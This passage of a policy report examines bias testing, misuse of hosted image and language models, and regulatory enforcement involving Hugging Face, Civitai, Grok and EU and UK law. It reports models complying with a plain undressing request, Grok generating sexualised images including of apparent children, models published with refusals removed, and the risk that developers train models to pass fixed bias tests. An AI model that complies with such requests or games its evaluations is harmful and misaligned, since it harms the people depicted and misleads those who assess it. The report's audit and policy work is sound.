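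For a language model, the host could combine questions about individual people with forced choices, pairs of résumés and opposite political requests. It would need to run these tests in several wordings and languages, and repeat them enough times to estimate the noise. For an image model, it could request pictures of the same occupations from every new version. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes a similar audit that used one standard request for 27 generators and collected 51,300 pictures. The host should publish a separate result for each test instead of a single combined grade, and should regularly change some of the questions so that developers cannot train models to pass.

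When an uploader advertises a model for a particular purpose, the host can choose better tests. If the model's page says it can rank job applicants, the host should at least test it on matched résumés before recommending it. These tests can show at most how the model responds to controlled examples under the host's own instructions.

Several companies provide tools for measuring bias. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, launched in 2020, lets customers calculate impact ratios and differences in error rates from their own data. Microsoft started Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for similar comparisons. In 2022 Hugging Face added tests to its Evaluate library that check language models for toxic text, hurtful completions and differences in how respectfully they describe groups. Customers have to choose to run these tools, and to compare decisions across groups they also have to supply the outcomes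 and each person's group. EU law allows companies to use some of that information only under strict conditions.

A host cannot measure a real impact ratio in advance, because the ratio depends on who applies, what instructions the model receives and where the employer sets the cut-off score. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore say that their results do not certify any model as fair, and they recommend that companies test on real applicants and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

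Even the deployer cannot measure everything. It can calculate selection rates once the tool has processed enough applicants, but it learns whether someone was suitable only after they have worked there for some months. It rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done. It can therefore identify false positives from its records, but it would have to hire some applicants the tool rejected to learn how many suitable ones it had turned away.

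## Whether platforms can detect and reduce misuse

The case for a duty to prevent misuse assumes that a platform can recognise misuse before a victim reports it, and that stopping it on one site reduces it overall. Kamachee and colleagues accept both assumptions. Sceptics expect people turned away by one site to go to another.

If a platform blocks 100 people from making a fake nude and 70 of them make one on another site, the block has prevented 30 fakes and displaced 70. To measure this, a researcher would have to count attempts on both sites before and after the block was introduced. Outsiders rarely have that data, because the platforms hold the logs. Most of the evidence therefore concerns which checks platforms run and which files reappear after a ban.

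### The AI Forensics audit

In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin published the most detailed audit of a model-hosting platform, for the European non-profit AI Forensics. They examined the code of Hugging Face's Spaces, the models behind them and visitors' requests.

On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces, up to 100 in each of 14 generative tasks. A language model, GLM-5.2, then read the source code of the image and video Spaces and judged whether the author had added any moderation. About 3% of the Spaces checked their output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. In a letter to Hugging Face, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) puts the number of Spaces at nearly 500, which means about 15 checked their output. Most of these used a detector that comes with Stable Diffusion. It examines each finished picture, and if it finds explicit content, the visitor gets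 an error message instead.

The researchers next identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain request to undress her, without trying to bypass refusals. Seven of the top nine models complied. The altered pictures kept the woman's face and pose, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026).

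Finally, the researchers spent a week running their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used Google's Gemma 4 model to sort these by type and checked a subset by hand. Gemma classed 73% of the requests, about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. Only 3.6% of the requests concerned someone recognisable, such as a celebrity.

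The model also classified 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, as targeting a child. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a follow-up note from the same organisation, gives a figure of up to 4.5%, apparently of all requests, which would be about 49.

Some of the material was in plain text. Users had posted pages on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well each preserved a person's face. A moderator could find these pages with an ordinary search.

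### Reading the audit's numbers

The 3% figure is the share of Spaces whose developers wrote a check into the code. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* treats it as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy, but the audit did not measure enforcement. Measuring it would require knowing how many Spaces break the rules and how many of those the company removes. Even if Hugging Face deleted every abusive Space within an hour of a report, the share with built-in checks could still be 3%.

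The code review also misses safeguards outside the Space's own code. Two of the nine models did not comply with the request, and if a Space sends pictures to another company's servers, that company may filter them. The researchers reviewed only the most popular Spaces, which are weak evidence about the other 1.5 million, and they excluded private and restricted-access Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models too because a missing filter matters little when the underlying model cannot produce explicit pictures. But nine models are a small sample from one category, and TechRepublic rightly warns that the test does not show that every model on the site is unsafe.

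The requests are good evidence of demand, but the number of people who made them is unknown. To protect privacy, the researchers stored no account or device information, so one visitor could have sent dozens. Every request failed, so some people probably reworded theirs and tried again, and a reworded request does not count as a duplicate. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

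Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they never advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise themselves that way, but not necessarily for image editing in general. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse sexual requests, so free demos without filters may attract an unusually large share of the people who make them.

None of this overturns the main finding. Even if half the requests to sexualise someone were repeats or classification errors, more than 300 would remain from one week, on demos that nobody had promoted.

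### Hugging Face's reply

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them. The company replied publicly in WIRED, and Senator Maggie Hassan summarises the reply in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and how many tools it had removed. In France, the high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two national bodies (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

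Some argue that moderation is impossible because a Space can run almost any program its author writes, so Hugging Face has no single point at which to insert a filter for all Spaces. Bouchaud and Faddoul answer that most of the relevant Spaces are much more alike than this suggests. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces that were "trending" when they checked, 83% used Gradio, a toolkit for building demos that also lets other programs send requests to most of those demos.

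The two researchers built a prototype that uses this connection to test Spaces automatically. One detector checks the resulting picture for sexual content, and another measures whether the face still matches the one in the original photograph. Both tests are needed because a nude image that doesn't depict a particular person is not NCII. Free software already exists for both. In August 2026, the prototype found several Spaces that could undress the person in a photograph.

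The note does not give an error rate or say how many Spaces the prototype tested. It lists two limitations. The result depends on the threshold for a matching face, and a nudity detector can miss sexualised pictures in which the person stays dressed. The test also needs an uploaded photograph, so it does not cover celebrities whom a model can depict without one. About a sixth of the trending Spaces did not use Gradio.

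Hugging Face and its critics may both be right, because filtering every visitor's prompt is a different job from testing each demo. The company could test each image-editing Space whenever someone publishes or changes it, without intercepting visitors' requests, and take a failing Space offline until its author adds a filter. This would not satisfy people who want every output checked, but it would deal with the tools that comply with a plain request.

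### Safeguards in training

Developers can first act to prevent misuse when they select training data. Kamachee and colleagues recount that Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, which contained a substantial amount of pornography and also child abuse material. Comparing a dataset with lists of known abuse images finds only pictures that hotlines and police have already catalogued. A model trained on lawful pornography and ordinary photographs of children may also be able to combine the two, so a developer who wants to rule that out has to remove the pornography as well. OpenAI reported filtering explicit pictures out of the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator.

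LAION's later clean-up of the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. In early 2025 Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Many of those downloads came from programs rather than people, but the number shows that a model can remain in use long after a fault is found in its data. Scanning is therefore far more useful before a dataset goes online.

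A fine-tuning service can use software to detect that a folder holds twenty photographs of the same face. The software cannot determine whether that person consented or is the customer, so the service would have to ask for proof of consent. Nobody knows how many customers would then give up and how many would train a model on their own computers instead.

Limits on fine-tuning probably prevent less misuse now than they would have in 2022. DreamBooth, a technique from that year, needed three to five pictures of a person and a round of training, while the image-editing models in the audit needed one picture and no training.

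Checking a finished LoRA file is legally as well as technically difficult for a host, because generating child abuse images to test the file may itself be a crime. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a way to check whether someone fine-tuned a model on such images without generating any. The method combines several tests of the model's parameters and internal calculations. The paper recommends controlled experiments as the next step, so it is too early to say how often the method would flag a model that was not trained on such images.

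### Checks when a model is listed

The easiest check on a new model is to read its name and tags. Before 2025 this would have found most models of real people on Civitai, because the site had a "Celebrity" tag and uploaders used it. Hawkins and colleagues relied on that tag for their study of the site. The people depicted ranged from world-famous stars to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the models had tags or descriptions that indicated sexual use. Civitai already banned sexual images of identifiable people at the time, and it could have found these models by searching its own site.

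Labels become less reliable once a platform bans what they describe. A hash is harder to evade, because it is a short code calculated from the file itself and doesn't change when someone renames the file. Civitai calculates one for every model. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the models that Civitai deleted in 2025, with their hashes. 404 Media used that list, together with a website run by the people who had saved the files, to find copies on Hugging Face under meaningless names. Hugging Face could easily compare every upload with such a list. This would catch only exact copies of models that someone had already identified, but those were the files that users were moving.

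Hugging Face already checks uploads for malicious code. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, a partner company scans the models, and users can see the result before they download. Recognising malicious code is easier than recognising a person's face in a set of weights, but harder than matching fingerprints.

Licences and restricted access depend on the honesty of the people who download a model. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence and a user agreement, but Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable once people have the weights. A licence may still help a platform, because the platform can remove a derived model for breaking the parent model's terms without having to show that the derived model is illegal. Gorwa and Veale call this use of licences creative but "potentially unsustainable". Someone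 also has to notice the breach before the platform can act, and a model's maker has little reason to look for one.

### Filters on running models

Two image generators released in 2022 come close to an experiment on safeguards. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April and kept it on its own servers. The company blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, checked generated images, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that anyone who downloaded it could switch off. Researchers later got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make fake nudes of particular individuals. Models derived from Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images.

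The comparison is good evidence that a company can keep most of this misuse off its own service. It is much weaker evidence that total misuse fell, because anyone whom DALL-E 2 refused could use Stable Diffusion four months later. The American hotline for missing and exploited children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These include grooming guides as well as images, and part of the rise may reflect better reporting. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, announced that it had found 26,362% more realistic AI videos of child abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The increase is clear, although a percentage that large means that the foundation had found very few in 2024.

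Filters vary in what they catch. After critical press reports, Civitai made its image generator refuse prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that the filter stopped requests for two of the most famous singers but still allowed sexual images of other celebrities. A longer list of blocked names would have helped on Civitai, where people typed a name, but it would do almost nothing for the image-editing demos that AI Forensics ran, because users there supplied a photograph instead of a name and about 96% of the requests concerned people who were not recognisable.

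A classifier that analyzes the whole request is more useful than a word list. Visitors to the AI Forensics demos wrote in 33 languages, so an English word list would have missed many of their requests, but an open-weight model sorted all 1,081. A platform could use a similar model to decide which requests to refuse. It would sometimes refuse a harmless request, and it may allow a vague prompt attached to a revealing picture.

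Checks on a model's output don't depend on how the user words the request. The detector that comes with Stable Diffusion flags all kinds of explicit images, including those of invented adults and of people who consented. Adding face comparison, as in Bouchaud and Faddoul's prototype, would allow images of invented adults but still block someone editing their own photograph.

Rate limits, which cap how much one user can generate, work much better against some kinds of misuse than others. A limit of 50 messages a day would have greatly slowed the flood of GPT-4chan posts on 4chan, but it would not protect a woman from a classmate who needs to generate only one picture of her.

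Abuse reports also work poorly for models run on a platform, because at first only the person who requested the output sees it. Victims learn of an image when someone shares it, and by then it may carry no trace of the demo that made it. Outsiders can report the demo or model itself. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes how the publication sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, some of them teenagers. The company removed some of the models and left others up.

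### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

Civitai's ban on models of real people is the best available test of whether banned models move to other platforms. In May 2025 the company told users that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules, then announced that it would remove all models of real people after a short delay. Users had already begun to organise an archive on Discord, a chat service, and some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and by July 404 Media had found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, or about one in ten.

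The true share is probably higher, because one reporter was searching only one site and the Discord group, which had hundreds of members, was still uploading. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, so a tenth of the models could account for far more than a tenth of the use. The ban also could not undo the downloads that Hawkins and colleagues had already counted, which averaged more than 400 per model.

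But the archivists had disguised the copies, so visitors could find them only if they knew about the archivists' separate website. That is a much bigger obstacle for a teenager who has just had the idea than for a regular on the Discord server. The ban may have helped less famous women most, because archivists had less reason to save models that few people wanted. Without download figures for the copies, nobody can say how far use of these models fell.

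Part of the displacement was avoidable. Civitai's delay gave makers time to retrieve their lawful work, but it also gave archivists time to copy everything else. Civitai could have hidden the models on the day of the announcement and let uploaders collect their own files afterwards. The archivists also needed a site that would accept thousands of disguised files, and they used Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy does not expressly ban models of real people, and the company did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate them. In June 2026, Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting nudification tools aimed at senior American politicians. Displacement would have been smaller if the two platforms had shared a rule and a list of file fingerprints.

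Some models never pass through a public site. Of the 19 makers whom Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models in private Discord groups, and six of those listed no other outlet. The researchers recruited partly through Discord, so the share among all makers is probably lower. These makers produced things such as anime characters and teaching materials, and showed no evident wish to hide abuse. Private channels are therefore already a normal way to distribute models. Stricter public platforms could make them more popular, though private groups are smaller and harder for strangers to join.

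Closing a site where people share deepfakes does not shut down the services that make them. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* credits the closure of MrDeepFakes with some progress against the spread of deepfake nudes, but finds the nudification services as entrenched as ever. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that more of these services can now turn one photograph into a short explicit video, and that they still find customers through mainstream platforms. They have their own websites and payment systems, so a filter on Hugging Face's demos would not reach them directly and could only remove a free alternative.

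### Models for hacking

Most research on misuse concerns sexual imagery, but platforms also host language models that could help criminals break into computers. Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests, but other people remove these safeguards and publish the modified models. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 6,500 models tagged as having no such safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

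Platforms can easily find these models because their makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards, but deciding which ones to take down is much harder. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or to generate malicious code, and a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. A developer of software that removes safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replied in effect that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is different.

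In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that others with similar descriptions were still available, including one whose makers boasted of testing it on ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had treated them differently. Nvidia's purchase of the company makes a staff shortage a less convincing excuse for leaving such models up.

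The danger depends on how capable the underlying model is. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on known weaknesses in web browsers, and the model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. A platform could use results like these to prioritize altered versions of the few models that are good at hacking. Most of the 6,500 are probably much less capable.

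Strict filters can also obstruct legitimate security work. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company analysed the intrusion largely with AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that safeguards on American commercial models obstructed the defenders, so they turned to an open-source Chinese model. A filter has trouble telling an attacker from a defender when both submit the same malicious code. The defenders could run the Chinese model themselves, which is a good argument for hosting capable open models, but a weaker one for hosting a model advertised for ransomware.

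### Removing the wrong models

There is much less evidence about wrongful removals than about models that platforms failed to remove. In an early case, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the platform had taken down models imitating the Chinese president's singing voice but left the American president's online, some weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site. A singing parody of a head of state does little harm, and many countries protect it as political speech. Hugging Face may have had a reason for treating the two differently, but from outside it looks like a concession to a government.

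Broad rules remove lawful models even when moderators apply them correctly. Civitai's ban covered every real person, so it also removed two models of Vladimir Putin that people might have used for satire. Such cases were probably a small minority, since most of the deleted models depicted female celebrities. Nobody has counted how many of the 50,000 deleted models had an innocent purpose, and a file's name is not enough to determine that.

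Automated detection would introduce errors, and their number depends heavily on which models the platform scans. Suppose that 10,000 of Hugging Face's 2.9 million models are abusive, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 abusive models and about 28,900 others, so about three out of four flagged models would not be abusive. If the platform first narrowed the search to 100,000 image models that included all the abusive ones, the same detector would wrongly flag only 900, and about nine in ten flagged models would be abusive. A moderator could then check all 9,900 flagged models before deleting any, which would take about 825 hours at five minutes each.

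## How compliance is checked and enforced

A host could run many of these checks with free software, but has little reason to if nobody would notice that it hadn't. Supporters of legal duties expect companies to change their products once a regulator can fine them. When the EU's nudification ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that if providers did too little, the Commission "will not hesitate to hold them to account", according to the European Commission. Sceptics expect the duties to produce risk reports, audit summaries and consent checkboxes, but little change in the products. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. In APA-OTS's *Schilling/van Sparrentak/Grüne* (2026), Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green in the European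 Parliament, calls a ban without enforcement a mere scarecrow.

### What each kind of check can see

Companies know most about their own products, so lawmakers often begin by making them report on themselves. However, a company can describe a risk every year without reducing it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had failed to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from scam advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. But those reports now help the Commission show that Meta knew about the problem.

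An outside auditor can examine data that the public never sees. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor and supplies the data. The auditor also checks only what the law requires. Under New York City's Local Law 144, for example, an auditor must compare how a hiring tool treats different groups but does not have to check whether it picks good workers.

Regulators can demand internal documents. Ofcom, the British media regulator, sent legally binding requests to the social network X within about a week of opening a case against it. Companies must answer such requests accurately, completely and on time or risk a fine (Ofcom, 2026). Such requests are the best way to learn what a company's logs contain or how many people work on safety, provided the regulator knows what to ask for and has staff who can understand the reply.

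Complaints cost a regulator very little to collect, but people complain only if they know about the harm and where to report it. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself at least knows that something is wrong, but a job applicant rejected by a biased model usually does not.

Researchers can test a product directly, as AI Forensics did when it asked image models on Hugging Face to undress a woman. They see what the system does on that day, but not how many people use it or which safeguards run in the background. The law also limits what they may upload. Regulators can run similar tests. Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and its chatbot Grok for February and March 2026, using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

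A lawsuit can reveal facts that a company would not otherwise publish. In Derek Mobley's case against Workday, for example, the company disclosed how many job applications its software had processed. But someone has to file the suit and pursue it for years, and a settlement can end it before the court examines the software.

Payment firms can see what a site sells, and they can cut off its income without proving that it broke a law. In 2025 they pushed Civitai into banning models of real people while regulators were still working on their rules. They can act fast partly because they don't have to give anyone a hearing. They have little reason to act against bias, since a biased hiring tool is unlikely to embarrass the firm that processes its subscriptions. They also have no power over files that people share for free.

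### New York's missing audits

Local Law 144 is the longest-running test of whether requiring employers to check for bias changes what they do. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the audit summaries and candidate notices the law requires, searching much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

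Fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. Wright and colleagues did not conclude that noncompliance was widespread, because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may give the tool's score no more weight than an interview and so fall outside the city's narrow definition, or may be breaking the law. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website cannot tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

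The study does not establish how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 20 did, the 18 audits would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, they would mean 9%. Searching careers pages cannot show which is closer to the truth, so the study provides good evidence that the public cannot check compliance but little evidence of how many employers broke the law.

The audits the students found are also hard to interpret. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may treat groups that evenly, but an employer that received a bad result could also stop using the tool, decide that the law did not cover it, or not publish the audit. The published results are therefore probably better than those of the tools in use.

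An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 examined how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department can ask employers questions that students cannot, but it relied mainly on complaints and received two in that time. When the auditors tested the city's 311 helpline, about three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

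The department had also reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, but the gap is too wide for that to be the whole explanation. The department's reviewers missed or excused most of what the auditors noticed.

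Two complaints in two years are very weak evidence of how many employers obey the law, because applicants rarely know that software ranked them, and most who called the helpline would not have managed to file a complaint.

A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one every day for a year could in theory owe about $546,000. But if violations are unlikely to be detected, a rational employer will discount that figure heavily. The department broadly accepted the Comptroller's recommendations, but it is unclear whether this has led to fines in 2026.

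Compliance would be much easier to check if the city's law required every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Publishing neither would then be a violation, and an employer that lied would have to sign a false statement. Employers that use no software would have more paperwork, but a one-sentence statement is a small burden compared with an audit.

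### The first day of the EU ban

On 2 December 2026, the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission wrote to Meta, Apple's App Store, Google Play and Google Search about nudification apps on their services. It asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including children, from downloading illegal apps.

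The Commission sent these requests under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places duties on app stores and search engines even when they did not build the apps. The Commission can open a formal case if the answers are poor, but a request is not itself an accusation. Starting with app stores and search engines was sensible because many people find these apps through a few companies, and an app store can remove many apps faster than a regulator can trace their operators.

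The AI Act governs action against the operators themselves, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has exclusive power over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. The Commission also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise the rest, with some exceptions.

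The Commission is responsible for Grok on both grounds, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and the chatbot is built into X. A national authority is responsible for a nudification site that sends photographs to Alibaba's Qwen model, because the site's operator did not develop Qwen. In most cases, a national authority is also responsible for a hobbyist's demo on Hugging Face. An advertising agency that used Grok to make a prohibited picture would answer to the authority in its own country, although the Commission would deal with xAI.

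The Commission has opened an online complaint tool, but it covers only systems within the AI Office's remit. For anything else, people have to complain to a national authority or go to court. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself rarely knows which site made it, let alone who trained its model. She may well complain to the wrong office, and the authorities could spare her trouble by forwarding complaints to each other.

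A national authority that wants action against a system under the AI Office's control must ask the AI Office to act. Under recital 34 of the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office then has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. If Germany had asked about Grok on the day the ban began, it might have waited until April 2027 to learn whether the AI Office would investigate.

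Enforcement is also limited because, under Recital 32, officials may use information they obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If an app store's answers revealed that its owner's image generator lacked safeguards, the AI Office would probably have to obtain that evidence again by other means. It has strong powers to do so, including information requests, on-site inspections and recurring penalties. Recital 29 says the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, though this is more a promise about future budgets than a description of its current staff.

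### Countries without an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that supervise the AI Act. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce it. They urged the Commission to start infringement proceedings against countries that were late and to investigate nudification apps from the first day, without waiting for complaints. They also wanted the Commission to extend its existing cases against Meta to cover advertisements for such apps, according to APA-OTS.

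The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that Belgium's postal and telecommunications regulator will probably take the main role in enforcement and that the government has set aside money for it. The digital minister, Vanessa Matz, said that Belgium wanted several specialised bodies to share the work and so had to appoint each of them formally. Parliament had yet to approve the draft law, and no vote had been scheduled.

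The ban still applies to companies in these three countries. Victims there can go to court, but they would have to identify the operator, pay a lawyer and collect the evidence themselves. A public authority is supposed to take over that burden.

Germany is better prepared. Its Federal Network Agency took on the job in the summer and has received more than 40 new posts for its AI tasks, according to a Tagesspiegel report that Köver cites. Yet Indicator found nine of the ten biggest nudification sites still online in Germany and Italy on the first day. Neither country is on the Parliament members' list, so a missing authority cannot explain why those sites stayed up.

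The check is more useful as a baseline than as evidence that the ban failed, since no regulator could identify, give a hearing to and shut down ten foreign operators in one morning. The sites had more than 38 million visits in October, about a sixth of them from the EU, and anyone can repeat the count in the spring. If EU visits fell while visits elsewhere held steady, that would suggest the ban was working, though people who hide their location would make the comparison less reliable.

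Indicator's test picture showed nobody real, so an operator could reply that it would have stopped a photograph of a real woman who had not consented. Regulators will face the same problem, so Mantzarlis argues that they need either full access to how these sites process pictures or legal protection for tests with photographs that real people have donated. A donated photograph would make a much better test, because a stranger could upload it and the tester could see whether the site asked for more than a ticked box.

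Political pressure for enforcement is strong, at least in the Parliament. Its president, Roberta Metsola, urged member states in October to enforce the ban and told MEPs that deepfake sites had targeted 60 of them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). Shultz and colleagues had counted 50.

### Grok and X

The most closely watched case so far began before the ban existed. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found they could post a photograph of someone and ask Grok to undress the person or put them in a sexual pose. The results appeared publicly on X. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample and counted sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. Some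 of those may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, but even a small fraction of 23,000 would amount to many serious crimes.

Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened a case under the DSA on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 3 February Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation of X and xAI.

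During the same weeks, X stopped all Grok users, including paying ones, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes or sexual situations. The company also said it had removed the sexualised images of children and banned the users who made them, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. No regulator had reached a decision by then. The threat of a decision and the public anger may both have helped, but because they came together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

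The changes were also incomplete. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when asked, even when the user said the person had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform.

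The main question in the European case is whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require. Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X* reports that the Commission is also examining whether X should have submitted a special risk assessment before adding features that critically changed its risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item".

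X might argue that Grok is a separate product from another company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk report. This seems right for the version that answered requests inside users' posts. If the Commission accepted X's argument, any large platform could leave a dangerous feature out of its risk report by moving it to a sister company.

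Self-reporting failed here because the company left out the product that later caused the scandal. Regulators can learn more by demanding internal documents. According to internal documents that Vergnolle mentions, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A regulator that had seen that staffing figure in the autumn would have had good reason to ask questions.

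As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an outcome in the Grok case, and its earlier cases suggest a long wait. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in late 2025, took two years and concerned blue checkmarks and other matters unrelated to Grok. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. The Meta case about scam advertisements opened in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings in December 2026. Meta can still respond before any final decision.

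X is contesting the €120 million fine in the EU's General Court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The fine seems to have had some effect, since in July the Commission approved X's plan to end its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The nudification ban will not speed up the case over January's images, because the ban did not yet apply when people made them.

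### What Ofcom could and could not reach

Ofcom's investigation is also still open. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and complaint handling. During the investigation, Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could access pornography on X, which X fixed as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Before it can fine X, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. As of October, it had not issued one.

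The age-check repair is a small but clear example of enforcement changing a product without a fine. X's handling of hate and terrorist content is a less certain example. In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of such content faster, and its first quarterly figures met the agreed targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about whether X was removing the illegal content. A company can meet a speed target by reviewing reports quickly and leaving illegal posts up, so a regulator also needs to check a sample of the decisions.

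Britain's Online Safety Act leaves a gap for services that run AI models. It covers material that users share with each other or find through a search service, but it generally does not cover images that someone generates in a private conversation with a chatbot. Pornographic images are an exception, and the main duty there is to keep children from seeing them. Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok app, although it could investigate the same images when Grok posted them on X.

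Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The data protection investigation also covers xAI, because it concerns how the company used people's personal data, not where the picture appeared. A Hugging Face demo would raise a similar question to the Grok app, because the site lets users share models, but a picture that a visitor makes in a demo and saves to their own device may never count as shared.

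Data protection law has so far produced the quickest conclusion. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The case may have moved faster partly because the question was simpler. A privacy regulator can ask whether a company had a right to process someone's photograph in this way, whereas the Commission has to judge how a whole platform manages its risks.

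### Fines that companies do not pay

A finding has less effect if the company ignores it. In October 2026 Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total fined.

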